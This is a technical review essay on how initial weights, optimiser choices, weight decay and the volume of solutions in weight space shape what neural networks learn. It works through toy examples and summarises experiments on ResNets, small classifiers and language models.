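- **Start A** has one neuron with w = (0, 1) and v = 1, and another with w = (0, −1) and v = −1. The upward-pointing neuron responds to both examples and learns to classify them. The downward-pointing neuron responds to neither, so its slope is zero and training never changes it.
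- **Start B** has neurons with w = (1, 0) and w = (−1, 0), both with v = 1. Each responds to one example and turns towards it.

Both networks classify the training data perfectly, but the solution from start A has a smaller margin. To give each example an output of 1, its squared weights must add up to 8, compared with about 3.9 for the solution from start B. On the new input (1, −0.1), A outputs −0.1 however long it trains, because that output comes entirely from the neuron that training did not change. B's output on the same input is positive and keeps growing.

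The theorem for deep networks also applies only after the network has fitted the training data. By then the initial weights may already have determined which KKT point the network will approach.

### Three ways a recipe removes the start

Ordinary training differs from gradient flow in ways that can weaken the influence of the start. Das and colleagues analyse three of these differences in the small network abx from the last section, where gradient flow conserves the imbalance D = a² − b². Each difference changes D at a characteristic rate, and they call the sum of that rate over all training steps a clock. Below, η is the step size, λ the strength of weight decay and B the number of examples in a batch.

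At every step, weight decay multiplies a and b by 1 − ηλ, so it multiplies D by (1 − ηλ)². Over a whole run, D shrinks by a factor of about exp(−2λΣη), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If training starts at (2, 0.1), D falls from 3.99 to 0.54 when λΣη is 1, and to 0.01 when λΣη is 3.

**Finite, noisy steps: (1/B)Ση².** Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. One step replaces a with a − ηgb and b with b − ηga. When these are squared and subtracted, the terms proportional to η cancel, leaving

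D ← (1 − η²g²)D

If every step uses the full dataset, g falls to zero as the network converges, and D stops shrinking. Random batches keep g fluctuating with a variance proportional to 1/B, which determines the form of the clock. Das and colleagues started the toy network at (1, 6), where D is −35. Twenty full-batch steps of size 0.01 hardly changed D, while twenty of size 0.04 brought it to about −3. When they used batches whose targets cycled through 0, 1 and 2, D eventually came close to zero with both step sizes.

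The conflicting targets in that test kept the noise going indefinitely. A network that fits every training example has much less noise left, so the effect may fade during a long run, just when it would be needed. In larger linear networks the η² term can also have either sign, so the clock measures how far the imbalance can move, but the imbalance may not shrink.

Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's slopes have been. This gives a and b different multipliers, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel, and the total change scales with Ση. When η is 0.001, a change proportional to η can be a thousand times larger than one proportional to η².

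However, Adam only partly erased the initial imbalance when it used the full dataset at each step. D went from −35 to about −27 and then stalled, which Das and colleagues attribute to vanishing slopes. A simple approximation explains the value at which it stalled. If Adam's steps are about equal for every weight, a and b fall together and a − b stays at −5. The solution with ab = 1 and a − b = −5 is (0.19, 5.19), which gives D = −26.9. Under this approximation, Adam nearly conserved a − b but did not conserve D. Adam brought D close to zero only when it used random batches.

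### The experiment on image classifiers

Das and colleagues then tested whether these clocks describe real networks. The low-step-size SGD runs in the last section were part of a larger grid that combined the same 25 initial scales and ten seeds with five optimisers and five batch sizes, for a total of 6,250 trained networks. The scales ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard recipe's value. Every run lasted 300 passes through the data, with a step size that began at 0.001 and gradually fell. They kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, averaged test accuracy over the seeds, and measured the spread between the best and worst scales.

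At a batch size of 128, the spread was 26.5 percentage points for plain SGD and 4.3 for Adam. It was 4.7 for AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam, and 4.0 for Muon, a newer method that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Adam had no weight decay, so decay cannot explain its small spread.

Fitting the training data did not by itself remove the influence of the initial weights. Starting from the largest initial weight scale, SGD took about 79 passes to fit the data and had a validation accuracy of 59.5%. The version selected from its run was no more accurate. Adam fitted the data after about 15 passes, with an accuracy of 79.9%, and reached 85.1% with further training.

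SGD could lose its dependence on the scale too, but it needed larger steps, weight decay or both.

| SGD recipe | Spread, batch size 16 | Spread, batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.001, 300 passes | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| Step size 0.001, 5,000 passes | 21.9 | about 26 |
| Step size 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Step size 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Step size 0.01, weight decay 0.001 | 0.4 | 17.4 |
| Step size 0.01, weight decay 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
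| Step size 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The 5,000-pass runs, like those in several other rows of the table, used one seed and five scales. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, though the large ones are hard to attribute to chance.

At a batch size of 128, a standard tuned recipe removed the spread in accuracy between the smallest and largest initial weight scales, the only two tested. Both reached 94.2%. The recipe used a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images. At a batch size of 16, the same recipe was unstable, and runs with some seeds never fully recovered from a bad first pass.

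Deeper networks failed for a different reason. With low-step-size SGD at a batch size of 128, a 56-layer ResNet had a spread of 24.2 points, much like ResNet-9. But from the largest scale it reached only about 61% accuracy on its training data, so its poor test results came from a failure to train. ResNet-9 had fitted its training data but generalised badly.

### One clock value worked through

Consider SGD with a batch size of 128, a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.001. The training set had 40,000 images, so 300 passes make 93,750 steps. Ignoring the gradual fall in step size, the weight-decay clock reads

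93,750 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.94

In the toy network this would leave e^(−1.88), or 15%, of the initial imbalance. Raising the weight decay to 0.005 brings the clock to 4.7 and leaves less than 0.01%. The initial weights should therefore still matter in the first case and have almost no effect in the second. The measured spreads were 17.4 and 0.9 points, respectively.

As an independent check, a different recipe kept the clock value at 0.94 by dividing the step size by ten and multiplying the weight decay by ten. The spread was 18.5 points, close to the earlier 17.4.

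The clock predicts roughly when the spread collapses, but it is much worse at predicting the size of the spread. Without weight decay, the spread at this step size was 23.8 points. If it had shrunk in proportion to the imbalance, it would have been about 4 points at a clock value of 0.94, or about 9 after allowing for the falling step size. Equal values on different clocks also don't mean that training has erased the starting point to the same degree. SGD with a batch size of 16 and a step size of 0.01 also reached 4.7, on the noise clock, and its spread was still 9.7 points.

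The noise clock explains why training longer didn't help. For low-step-size SGD at a batch size of 128, it reaches only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. Adam's results also fit its own clock, Ση, which is about 750, 94 and 47 at batch sizes of 16, 128 and 256, where the spreads were 1.6, 4.3 and 5.3 points. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise the results, and they proved the underlying calculations only for linear networks.

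### Initial scale as a hidden step size

These ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by 25 therefore hardly changes what the layer computes, but it changes how the layer trains. The gradients become 25 times smaller and the weights are 25 times larger, so one SGD step turns the weights through an angle about 625 times smaller. Adam compensates for the smaller gradients, so the angle for its steps is only about 25 times smaller.

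The largest scale in the experiment was 25 times the smallest, so the experiment was to a considerable extent comparing effective step sizes. This alone would make Adam less sensitive to scale than SGD. It also weakens the 5,000-pass control, because those runs had about 33 times the total step size of the 300-pass runs, far short of 625 (25 squared). That much extra training doesn't close the gap, but the gap could still be due to effective steps that were too small.

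### Equal accuracy and different functions

The experiment supports a narrower claim than "training erases the starting point", since its averages over seeds hide any effect of the draw.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Two networks that each classify 94.2% of the test images correctly can disagree on as many as 11.6% of them if their errors never overlap. They can disagree far more on unfamiliar inputs, as the bracket-judging Transformers did. Das and colleagues did not compare the functions their networks had learned.

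Weight decay shrinks differences between starts that lead to the same minimum, but it can preserve the difference that sent two runs to separate minima. In a one-weight network with loss minima at −1 and +1, adding weight decay of 0.1 moves the minima to about −0.95 and +0.95, and the sign of the initial weight still determines which one training reaches.

Random networks tend to compute simple functions even before training, and some researchers credit this tendency with the success of deep learning. In Das and colleagues' experiment, the training recipes that preserved most of the starting point's influence generalised worst when the initial weights were large, while those that removed it generalised well from every scale of initial weights. Das and colleagues take this as evidence against choosing initial weights to improve accuracy once the recipe is good. The experiment compared only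 different scales in one small architecture, so it is weak evidence about simplicity in general.

### The initial weights' share in language models

Das and colleagues left language models to later work, but the weight-decay clock already has a close counterpart there. AdamW is the main optimiser for training language models. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that its weights are a moving average of past updates, in which old contributions fade exponentially. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, use this to calculate the share of the initial random weights after t steps. It is approximately

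(1 − ᾱ)^(t−1)

where ᾱ is the average of ηλ over the run. For small ᾱ this is nearly exp(−λΣη), so it depends on the same clock. With the common weight decay of 0.1, an average step size of 0.00015 and 100,000 steps, the clock reads 1.5 and the share is 22%.

Longer training need not reduce the share of the initial weights that survives if designers retune the weight decay as they scale up. *Power Lines* (2025) reports Wang and Aitchison's finding that, on image tasks, the best averaging time, measured in passes through the data, stays about the same as models and datasets grow. The surviving share depends on the number of passes divided by this averaging time, so a larger run tuned this way would erase no more of its initial weights than a smaller one with the same number of passes.

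Bergsma and colleagues hypothesise that the useful movement away from the initial weights comes from a high step size, not from weight decay. They reason that stronger decay also scales down the contribution of each update. This is in some tension with the emphasis on weight decay in the ResNet experiment, although there too decay worked best with steps large enough to move the weights.

The finished model can depend on its initial weights even if they make up only a small share of the average. Each update depends on the weights at the time, as Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge, so the initial weights can influence every later term.

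### A difference in scale that lasted

*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that differences in scale can persist in language models. The paper compares pairs of models trained from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order. One model in each pair had weight decay for part of the run, and both then continued under identical rules.

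In a model with 1.4 billion weights, decay during the first 44% of training left the treated weight matrices at 12% to 16% of their size in the untreated model. By the end of training, more than 15,000 steps later, they had recovered to only 60% to 66%. The treated model's loss was 0.26 higher than the untreated model's when the decay stopped, matched it after 73% of training, and finished 0.0275 (about 1%) lower.

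A simple approximation explains the slow recovery. Muon's updates have a roughly fixed size and lie nearly at right angles to the weights, so each step adds about the same amount to the squared length of the weight vector. Suppose it adds 1 per step, and two runs have squared lengths of 100 and 1,100, so the ratio of their lengths is 0.30. After 10,000 more steps, the squared lengths are 10,100 and 11,100. They still differ by 1,000, but the ratio of the lengths is now 0.95. In the meantime, the run with smaller weights takes larger steps relative to the size of its weights. Arefin and colleagues tested this by resetting the sizes of the weights when the decay stopped, in models with 162 million and 405 million weights, and found that smaller weights accounted for most of the eventual improvement.

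This qualifies the ResNet result for Muon, where a spread of 4.0 points also remained. Muon reduces the effect of scale but does not quickly remove it. The evidence is limited because the intervention took place during training and did not change the initial weights, and because most of the larger runs used a single seed. With AdamW, early decay improved the 162-million-weight model but not the 405-million-weight one.

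Changing the seed often has almost no effect on the final loss. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), a language model with 130 million weights reached a loss of 3.11 with Adam from each of four seeds. Plain SGD ended between 5.05 and 6.13, and a modified version of SGD between 3.24 and 3.26. The high losses under plain SGD look more like failed training than a lasting effect of the initial weights. Adam's four matching losses are what we would expect if training erased the starting point. But a loss averages over many predictions, so matching losses do not establish that the models learned the same function. Suzuki and colleagues could still tell models apart by their generated text when only the seed differed.

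## The case that the space of solutions decides

The argument that the space of solutions decides a network's behaviour, because most weight settings that fit the data behave alike, has three premises:

1. Random weights are far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one.
2. The same preference holds among the weight settings that fit the training data.
3. SGD arrives at each function about as often as random sampling from those fitting settings would.

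The true pattern in the data must also be simple. Otherwise typical solutions could agree with one another and all be wrong.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the argument its basic object. The parameter-function map takes each weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with it. Many settings can lead to the same function. If p(θ) is the distribution of the random weights, the probability that they compute a function f is

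P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

where 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. P(f) is the volume of f, meaning the share of weight space that computes it, as measured by p.

### A network small enough to count

Take a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 weight settings, which divide very unevenly among the 16 possible functions of the two inputs.

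| Function | Weight settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of 11 others, including x₁, AND and OR | 1 |
| Exclusive OR, its opposite, and NOT-AND | 0 |

"Always 0" is common because there are many ways to produce it. When b is −1, for instance, the neuron stays at 0 unless both other weights are 1. (It beats "always 1" partly because a sum of exactly zero counts as 0.)

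Now suppose the training data are (0, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 0. Four functions fit: always 0, x₁, "x₁ and x₂", and "x₁ but not x₂". Two of them output 1 on the unseen input (1, 1) and two output 0, so someone who counts functions would expect either output with equal probability. But 15 weight settings fit the data, and 13 of those output 0 on (1, 1). The two counts differ because the network can compute some functions with more weight settings than others.

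The same puzzle arises in large networks, where most of the functions that fit a training set score close to chance on new inputs but may take up very little of the weight space. Weight settings that agree can still be wrong. If the true function in the earlier example is "x₁ and x₂", those 13 settings all give the wrong answer on (1, 1).

### How strongly random networks favour simple functions

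Valle Pérez and colleagues did the counting by random sampling for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Seven inputs allow 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. They sampled as many as ten billion weight settings and found that the r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(128 ln 2 × r), so the most common one alone took up about 1% of the space. If this formula holds for every function, probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion can directly measure only about the first ten.

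The common functions were simple in the sense that a computer could compress their lists of 128 outputs into short descriptions. A general result about input-output maps led Valle Pérez and colleagues to expect this. It gives the upper bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) estimates the length of the function's shortest description, and a and b do not depend on f. The bound rules out common complicated functions, but it allows rare simple ones.

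A preference for individual simple functions may still not make simple functions likely as a group, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), a function that takes 100 more bits to describe is 2^90 times less likely, but functions of that complexity are about 1,000 times more likely as a group.

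Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this balance matters by weakening the preference for simple functions. They used ten-layer networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs flatten out at −1 and 1, and varied the standard deviation of the random initial weights from 1 to 8. With a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With 8, complicated functions dominated, although the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability. They then trained networks from both settings on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. On simple targets, networks that started at 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than networks that started at 1. On very complicated targets, both did badly. A larger spread of initial weights also made image classifiers perform worse on MNIST (handwritten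 digits) and CIFAR-10.

This is the best evidence that a preference for simplicity affects how trained networks behave, since earlier work had no good way to vary that preference. But the experiment changed only the scale of the initial weights. The two kinds of network had the same architecture and the same set of solutions. They differed in the measure, the rule for how much each region of weight space counts. A supporter of the view that initial weights decide behaviour can cite the same result, because changing the scale also changed where SGD started.

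### Why fitting the data keeps the preference

Conditioning on the training set S removes every function that gets an example wrong and rescales the rest. For any function that fits,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit S. The ratio between two fitting functions therefore stays the same. In the 27-setting example, "always 0" is 12 times as likely as "x₁ and x₂" both before and after training data arrive.

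If the true function takes up enough of the weight space, almost all the settings that fit the training data will usually have low error. Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability p. A setting that errs on more than a fraction t of all inputs will fit n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is less than e^(−tn). On average, then, the settings that fit the data but have error above t take up at most e^(−tn) of the space, while the settings that compute the true function take up p. With p = 2^(−100), n = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the high-error settings take up at most about one 20-trillionth as much space as the correct ones. The number of weights affects this bound only by changing p.

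In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved that this volume can be large enough in deep networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small ReLU network, of width w and depth d, explains the data. A larger network, of width W and depth D, can reproduce its function in very many ways. If a random setting of the larger network's weights fits n examples, it will usually be wrong by more than a chosen tolerance on at most a fraction of about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The larger network has about W²D weights, so this bound is tighter than one based on the number of weights when the small network is much narrower and not too deep. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes about Wε. For a network of width 100 with 1% of its labels wrong, this is about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

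The theorem covers random sampling, not SGD, and sets only an upper limit on the error. Nobody could carry out random sampling at this scale. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simple model of a network as a product of matrices, randomly sampled solutions that fit the training data generalise worse as width grows and better as depth grows. In this model, gradient descent provably does better than random sampling as width grows.

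### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

The premise about SGD is the least obvious, because an optimiser follows slopes and does not measure volumes directly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested it by training the same network a million times. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 images. Each run began with a new random draw of weights and stopped once the network fitted every example. They recorded its labels for 100 test images and counted two runs as the same function if all 100 labels agreed. About 10^30 sets of labels were possible, but a few tens accounted for 90% of the runs.

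They also needed each function's probability under random sampling, P(f | S). Guessing weights at random would never have fitted 10,000 images, so they sampled a million functions from a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width. The same few tens of functions dominated both samples, and the two methods usually gave them probabilities within a factor of ten. The 913 functions in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process sample. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

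Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole set of labels follows from 100 error rates, one for each image. Two methods that tend to mislabel the same few images will therefore agree about most of the 10^30 possible sets, which makes agreement easier to reach than that number suggests. The comparison also used an infinite-width approximation rather than volumes in the actual network.

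The match between the optimiser and the Gaussian process was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The optimiser's average test error was then 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process sample, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's runs. The optimiser often reached functions of very low volume. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker preference for simple functions among solutions that must also fit random labels.

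Networks that all fit the training data can also generalise differently depending on how they were trained. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the step size then lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues class such effects as second-order. They mainly asked why large networks generalise at all, and the effects are small in that context. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* makes a similar case with 13 training methods, two of which used no gradients. All 13 produced an image classifier that generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well. However, a doubling of the error rate is a substantial difference when comparing how two trained networks behave.

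In theory, SGD should match Bayesian sampling only roughly. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would resemble a true Bayesian sampler if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, which it generally isn't. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses the comparison in an older, narrower sense, to describe how SGD with a constant step size fluctuates around a single optimum rather than how often separate runs reach different functions.

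### Guessing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a guess-and-check method, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it labels all the training examples correctly, and otherwise draws again. They applied it to LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, using 2 to 32 training images from two classes. LeNet can fit that many images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so fitting the training data doesn't guarantee that it generalises. Yet the guessed networks did about as well as those trained by SGD. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't.

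Multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a large number lowers its loss without changing any predicted label, so Chiang and colleagues first rescaled each layer to a standard size. They then compared SGD with guess-and-check only among networks with similar losses. They say SGD would have done much better without this matching, because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with higher losses.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the initial weights had also lowered SGD's test accuracy. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 make this network's outputs large, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as the labels are right, and training nearly stops while some examples are still close to the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets with each method from 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights,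 SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard, smaller initial scale, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same because rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels this network assigns.

They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted every training example, but further training improved nearly all of them on test images. In this setting, the solutions SGD tends to find are better than typical solutions and take up only a small part of the space.

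Varying the network's size helped separate the optimiser's effect from the architecture's. Increasing width improved SGD's results but left those of guess-and-check mostly unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Increasing depth made guess-and-check's results worse, while SGD's either got worse or stayed the same, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed networks improved with width, but that result depended on how they normalised the loss, and Peleg and Hein found the opposite trend with a different normalisation.

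All these experiments used tiny training sets because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of training examples. If a network's outputs were uniformly random, matching 32 two-class labels would take about four billion guesses on average, and matching 30 ten-class labels would take 10^30.

### From 30 examples to 600

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got past this limit by estimating how many solutions there are instead of waiting to hit one. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or 1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, flips a few weights at a time and accepts the change with probability

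min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where the primes mark the accuracies after the change. It uses its current estimate of g and raises that estimate at every pair of accuracies it visits, which steers it towards rarer pairs. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

The table shows test accuracy for the basic network, which has about 76,000 weights and sorts images into ten classes. "Random solution" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training data. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

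| Images | Training examples | Random solution | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Wider and deeper versions mostly followed the same pattern, though in the deeper MNIST network the gap grew again between 300 and 600 examples. With more data, the test accuracies of random solutions also clustered more tightly around their most common value. Pakman and colleagues use these results to reconcile Peleg and Hein's findings with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who found that on larger datasets, typical low-loss solutions often generalised at least as well as carefully trained networks.

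A shrinking gap in percentage points can overstate how much gradient descent's advantage is fading, because both methods make fewer errors with more data. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Only the Fashion-MNIST result clearly suggests that gradient descent's relative advantage is disappearing, and 600 examples is still a very small training set.

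Typical solutions also need not be the best ones. A model trained on a large dataset fits any subset of that data, so it is a solution for the subset too, and it generalises better than models trained only on the subset. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that training on little data misses such solutions because solutions that generalise less well take up more volume.

Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution "generalises well" depends on the test data, so it cannot be determined from the training set or the weight space alone. They would rather start from the bias towards simple functions, which can be defined without test data, and treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of that bias when the target is simple.

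### Volume and attraction

This position differs from the claim that good solutions are attractors, though the two are easy to confuse because both predict that many starting points lead to similar networks. A function's volume is the amount of weight space that both fits the training data and computes that function, while its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Volume therefore doesn't depend on how weights move during training. Guess-and-check involves no such movement, because each guess is independent of the last.

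Guess-and-check and gradient descent can favour different functions even when a network has only one weight. Suppose the weight starts uniformly at random between 0 and 10. The loss is zero from 2 to 3, where the network computes function A, and from 7 to 9, where it computes function B. The loss rises to a single peak at 6 between these stretches, and it also rises towards 0 and 10. Guess-and-check finds B twice as often as A, because B's stretch is twice as long. Gradient descent with small steps ends at A from every start below 6, so it finds A 60% of the time.

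*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) gives the attraction version of the argument, in which the basins of good minima are so large that random initial weights almost certainly fall inside one. Mingard and colleagues (2020) connect the two versions. They argue that if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, basin sizes will probably follow the same ranking, since a moderate mismatch like the one above can't reverse it. Their random-label result fits this argument, because the differences in volume were smaller there and the match broke down.

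Changing the training rule can distinguish the two explanations, because it changes the basins but not the volumes. The effect of Adam's batch size therefore can't come from volume, and neither can the 13-point improvement that Peleg and Hein got from a smaller initial scale. Das and colleagues found a 26.5-point spread across initial scales with plain SGD, but Adam nearly removed it in the same network, so most of that spread can't come from volume either.

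Volume also can't determine the outcome of a single run when several functions that fit the data each take up a sizeable share of the space. If the counting rule and the nesting rule both had large volumes in the bracket-judging Transformers, this could explain why each kept appearing across many runs. But the rule a given model learned would still depend on its initial weights and the order of its data.

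## The case that small disturbances early in training decide

If several rules fit the training data, some detail of the individual run must determine which one a network learns, and that detail can be extremely small. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack mapped how the result of training a network with only nine weights depends on their initial values. (Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the slope for every weight.) The network had to learn exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

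For each map, they varied two of the initial weights from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept the other seven fixed. They trained a network from each of the 40,000 starting points for up to 200 passes through the data, and shaded each point by how long learning took. The maps showed intricate patterns rather than a clean border between the starting points that learned in time and those that didn't, and enlarging a complicated region revealed more detail.

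Maps of learning time can also look smooth where the finished networks differ. On an easier task, learning "or", Kolen and Pollack sorted the finished networks by the signs of their nine weights and found 37 classes in one region. Networks with almost identical starting weights could end in different classes. Kolen and Pollack admitted that the sorting was rough, and it counts two networks as different even if only the numbering of their neurons differs.

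They attributed the patterns to three things acting together: many attractors, a nonlinear rule and steps of finite size. The one-weight network with valleys at −1 and +1 shows how this works. With a step size of 0.1, the start at 3.5 jumped across the ridge and ended at −1, where smaller steps led to +1. Every start between about 3.32 and 4.32 also ends at −1. A start just above 4.32 lands so far across that the next step carries it back, and it ends at +1. Just above 4.53, starts end at −1 again. The bands keep alternating without end as the start approaches 4.58, each narrower than the last, and beyond that point the weight grows without limit. The start still determines the result exactly, but the closer it is to 4.58, the more decimal places are needed to predict the result.

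### Disturbing one copy

Kolen and Pollack used step sizes of around 3 on a toy problem. Kwok and colleagues looked for similar sensitivity in ResNet-20, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary settings. They copied a network, disturbed one copy, trained both with identical noise and measured the loss barrier between the two trained networks.

At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights produced a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough to produce one. The same disturbances had much less effect after 0.5% of training (125 of 25,000 steps), when the network had seen about a third of the training images once and the step size was still rising towards its full value. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

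Early in training, the direction of the disturbance hardly mattered, since random noise and an extra training step on a random batch both separated the copies. Later, the extra step had a larger effect than random noise of the same size, so a network can be stable against one kind of disturbance but not another.

Two copies that learned the same function could still have a barrier between them if their neurons were in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any reordering with the weight-matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues, but the barriers didn't shrink at all. This failure is stronger evidence against reordering because the same method does lower barriers somewhat between networks that started from different random weights. The method might still have missed a better match.

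There is other evidence that the copies differed in more than the order of their neurons. The earlier and larger the disturbance, the less similar the copies' internal activity became. Averaging the two copies' outputs also gave higher accuracy when their internal activity differed more, which suggests that they made different mistakes. This did not hold for a Transformer given further training on images. Average accuracy changed little despite the differences between copies, staying between 88% and 90% across all the training settings.

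Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth over training, in either the distance between the copies' weights or the barrier, although their paper's title compares the effect to a butterfly changing the weather. In a simple chaotic system, a small gap of size ε grows like εe^(λt), so a gap ten times larger at the start stays ten times larger until the growth levels off. In their experiments, disturbances of very different sizes produced nearly the same curves, so the smallest ones must have caught up early, and whatever drove the copies apart after that was slower. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

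Raising the step size more gradually at the start and using larger batches made the copies more stable, but using a wider, shallower network helped most. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the wide network trains more like one in the lazy regime. Combining the wide network with the slower rise in step size reduced the barriers further, but a disturbance at the very start still produced a barrier. Adam and weight decay made training less stable.

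### Further training of pretrained models

Networks that have already been trained are usually far more stable than randomly initialised ones. When Kwok and colleagues trained an image classifier on one dataset and then on another, longer initial training made the second stage less sensitive to disturbance. Moving from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to CIFAR-10 was also more stable than the reverse.

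Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues took versions of the language model BERT with 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, disturbed them during further training on several language tasks, and measured the barriers. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text supports or answers another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, could also become less stable with more pretraining when it was then trained on school mathematics.

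The less stable versions of BERT weren't worse at these tasks. The most heavily pretrained version had the highest test accuracy on both after further training, at 91% and 66%. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that later changes disrupt it more easily, but they didn't test this.

Copies whose weights were further apart had a larger barrier between them in the image classifiers, but distance and barrier were almost unrelated in the language models. A rule about stability learned from small image networks may therefore not carry over to language models, and few of the experiments used models with even a billion weights.

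### How a basin becomes riddled

In the one-weight example, a start inside one of the alternating bands is safe if someone knows it precisely enough. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that training can produce basins without any such safe regions. Their smallest example is a network with two neurons and four weights,

f(x) = ½v₁ tanh(√2 u₁x) + ½v₂ tanh(√2 u₂x)

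They train it on eight random points by gradient descent with no noise at all. Unpredictability arises in these steps:

1. If the two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. Such settings form a plane in the four-dimensional weight space, and a run that starts on the plane cannot leave it.
2. With a step size of 2.7, weights on this plane never settle. They jump about forever on a chaotic attractor, where a tiny gap between two runs grows by about 13% per step on average.
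3. Near the attractor but off the plane, the difference between the neurons shrinks by about 2% per step on average. Training therefore draws some of the surrounding starts onto the plane.
4. The average hides exceptions. The attractor contains rare repeating sequences of jumps, and near these the difference between the neurons grows. Over stretches of 32 steps, it grew 28.9% of the time.
5. A run that passes close to one of these leaks before it has reached the plane can escape. It may end on another plane, where the neurons are mirror images of each other, or its weights may grow without limit.
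6. Chaotic motion connects the leaks to the whole basin. The starts that reach a leak after one step, or ten, or a thousand, form thin wedges, and some wedge comes arbitrarily close to every start that ends on the plane.

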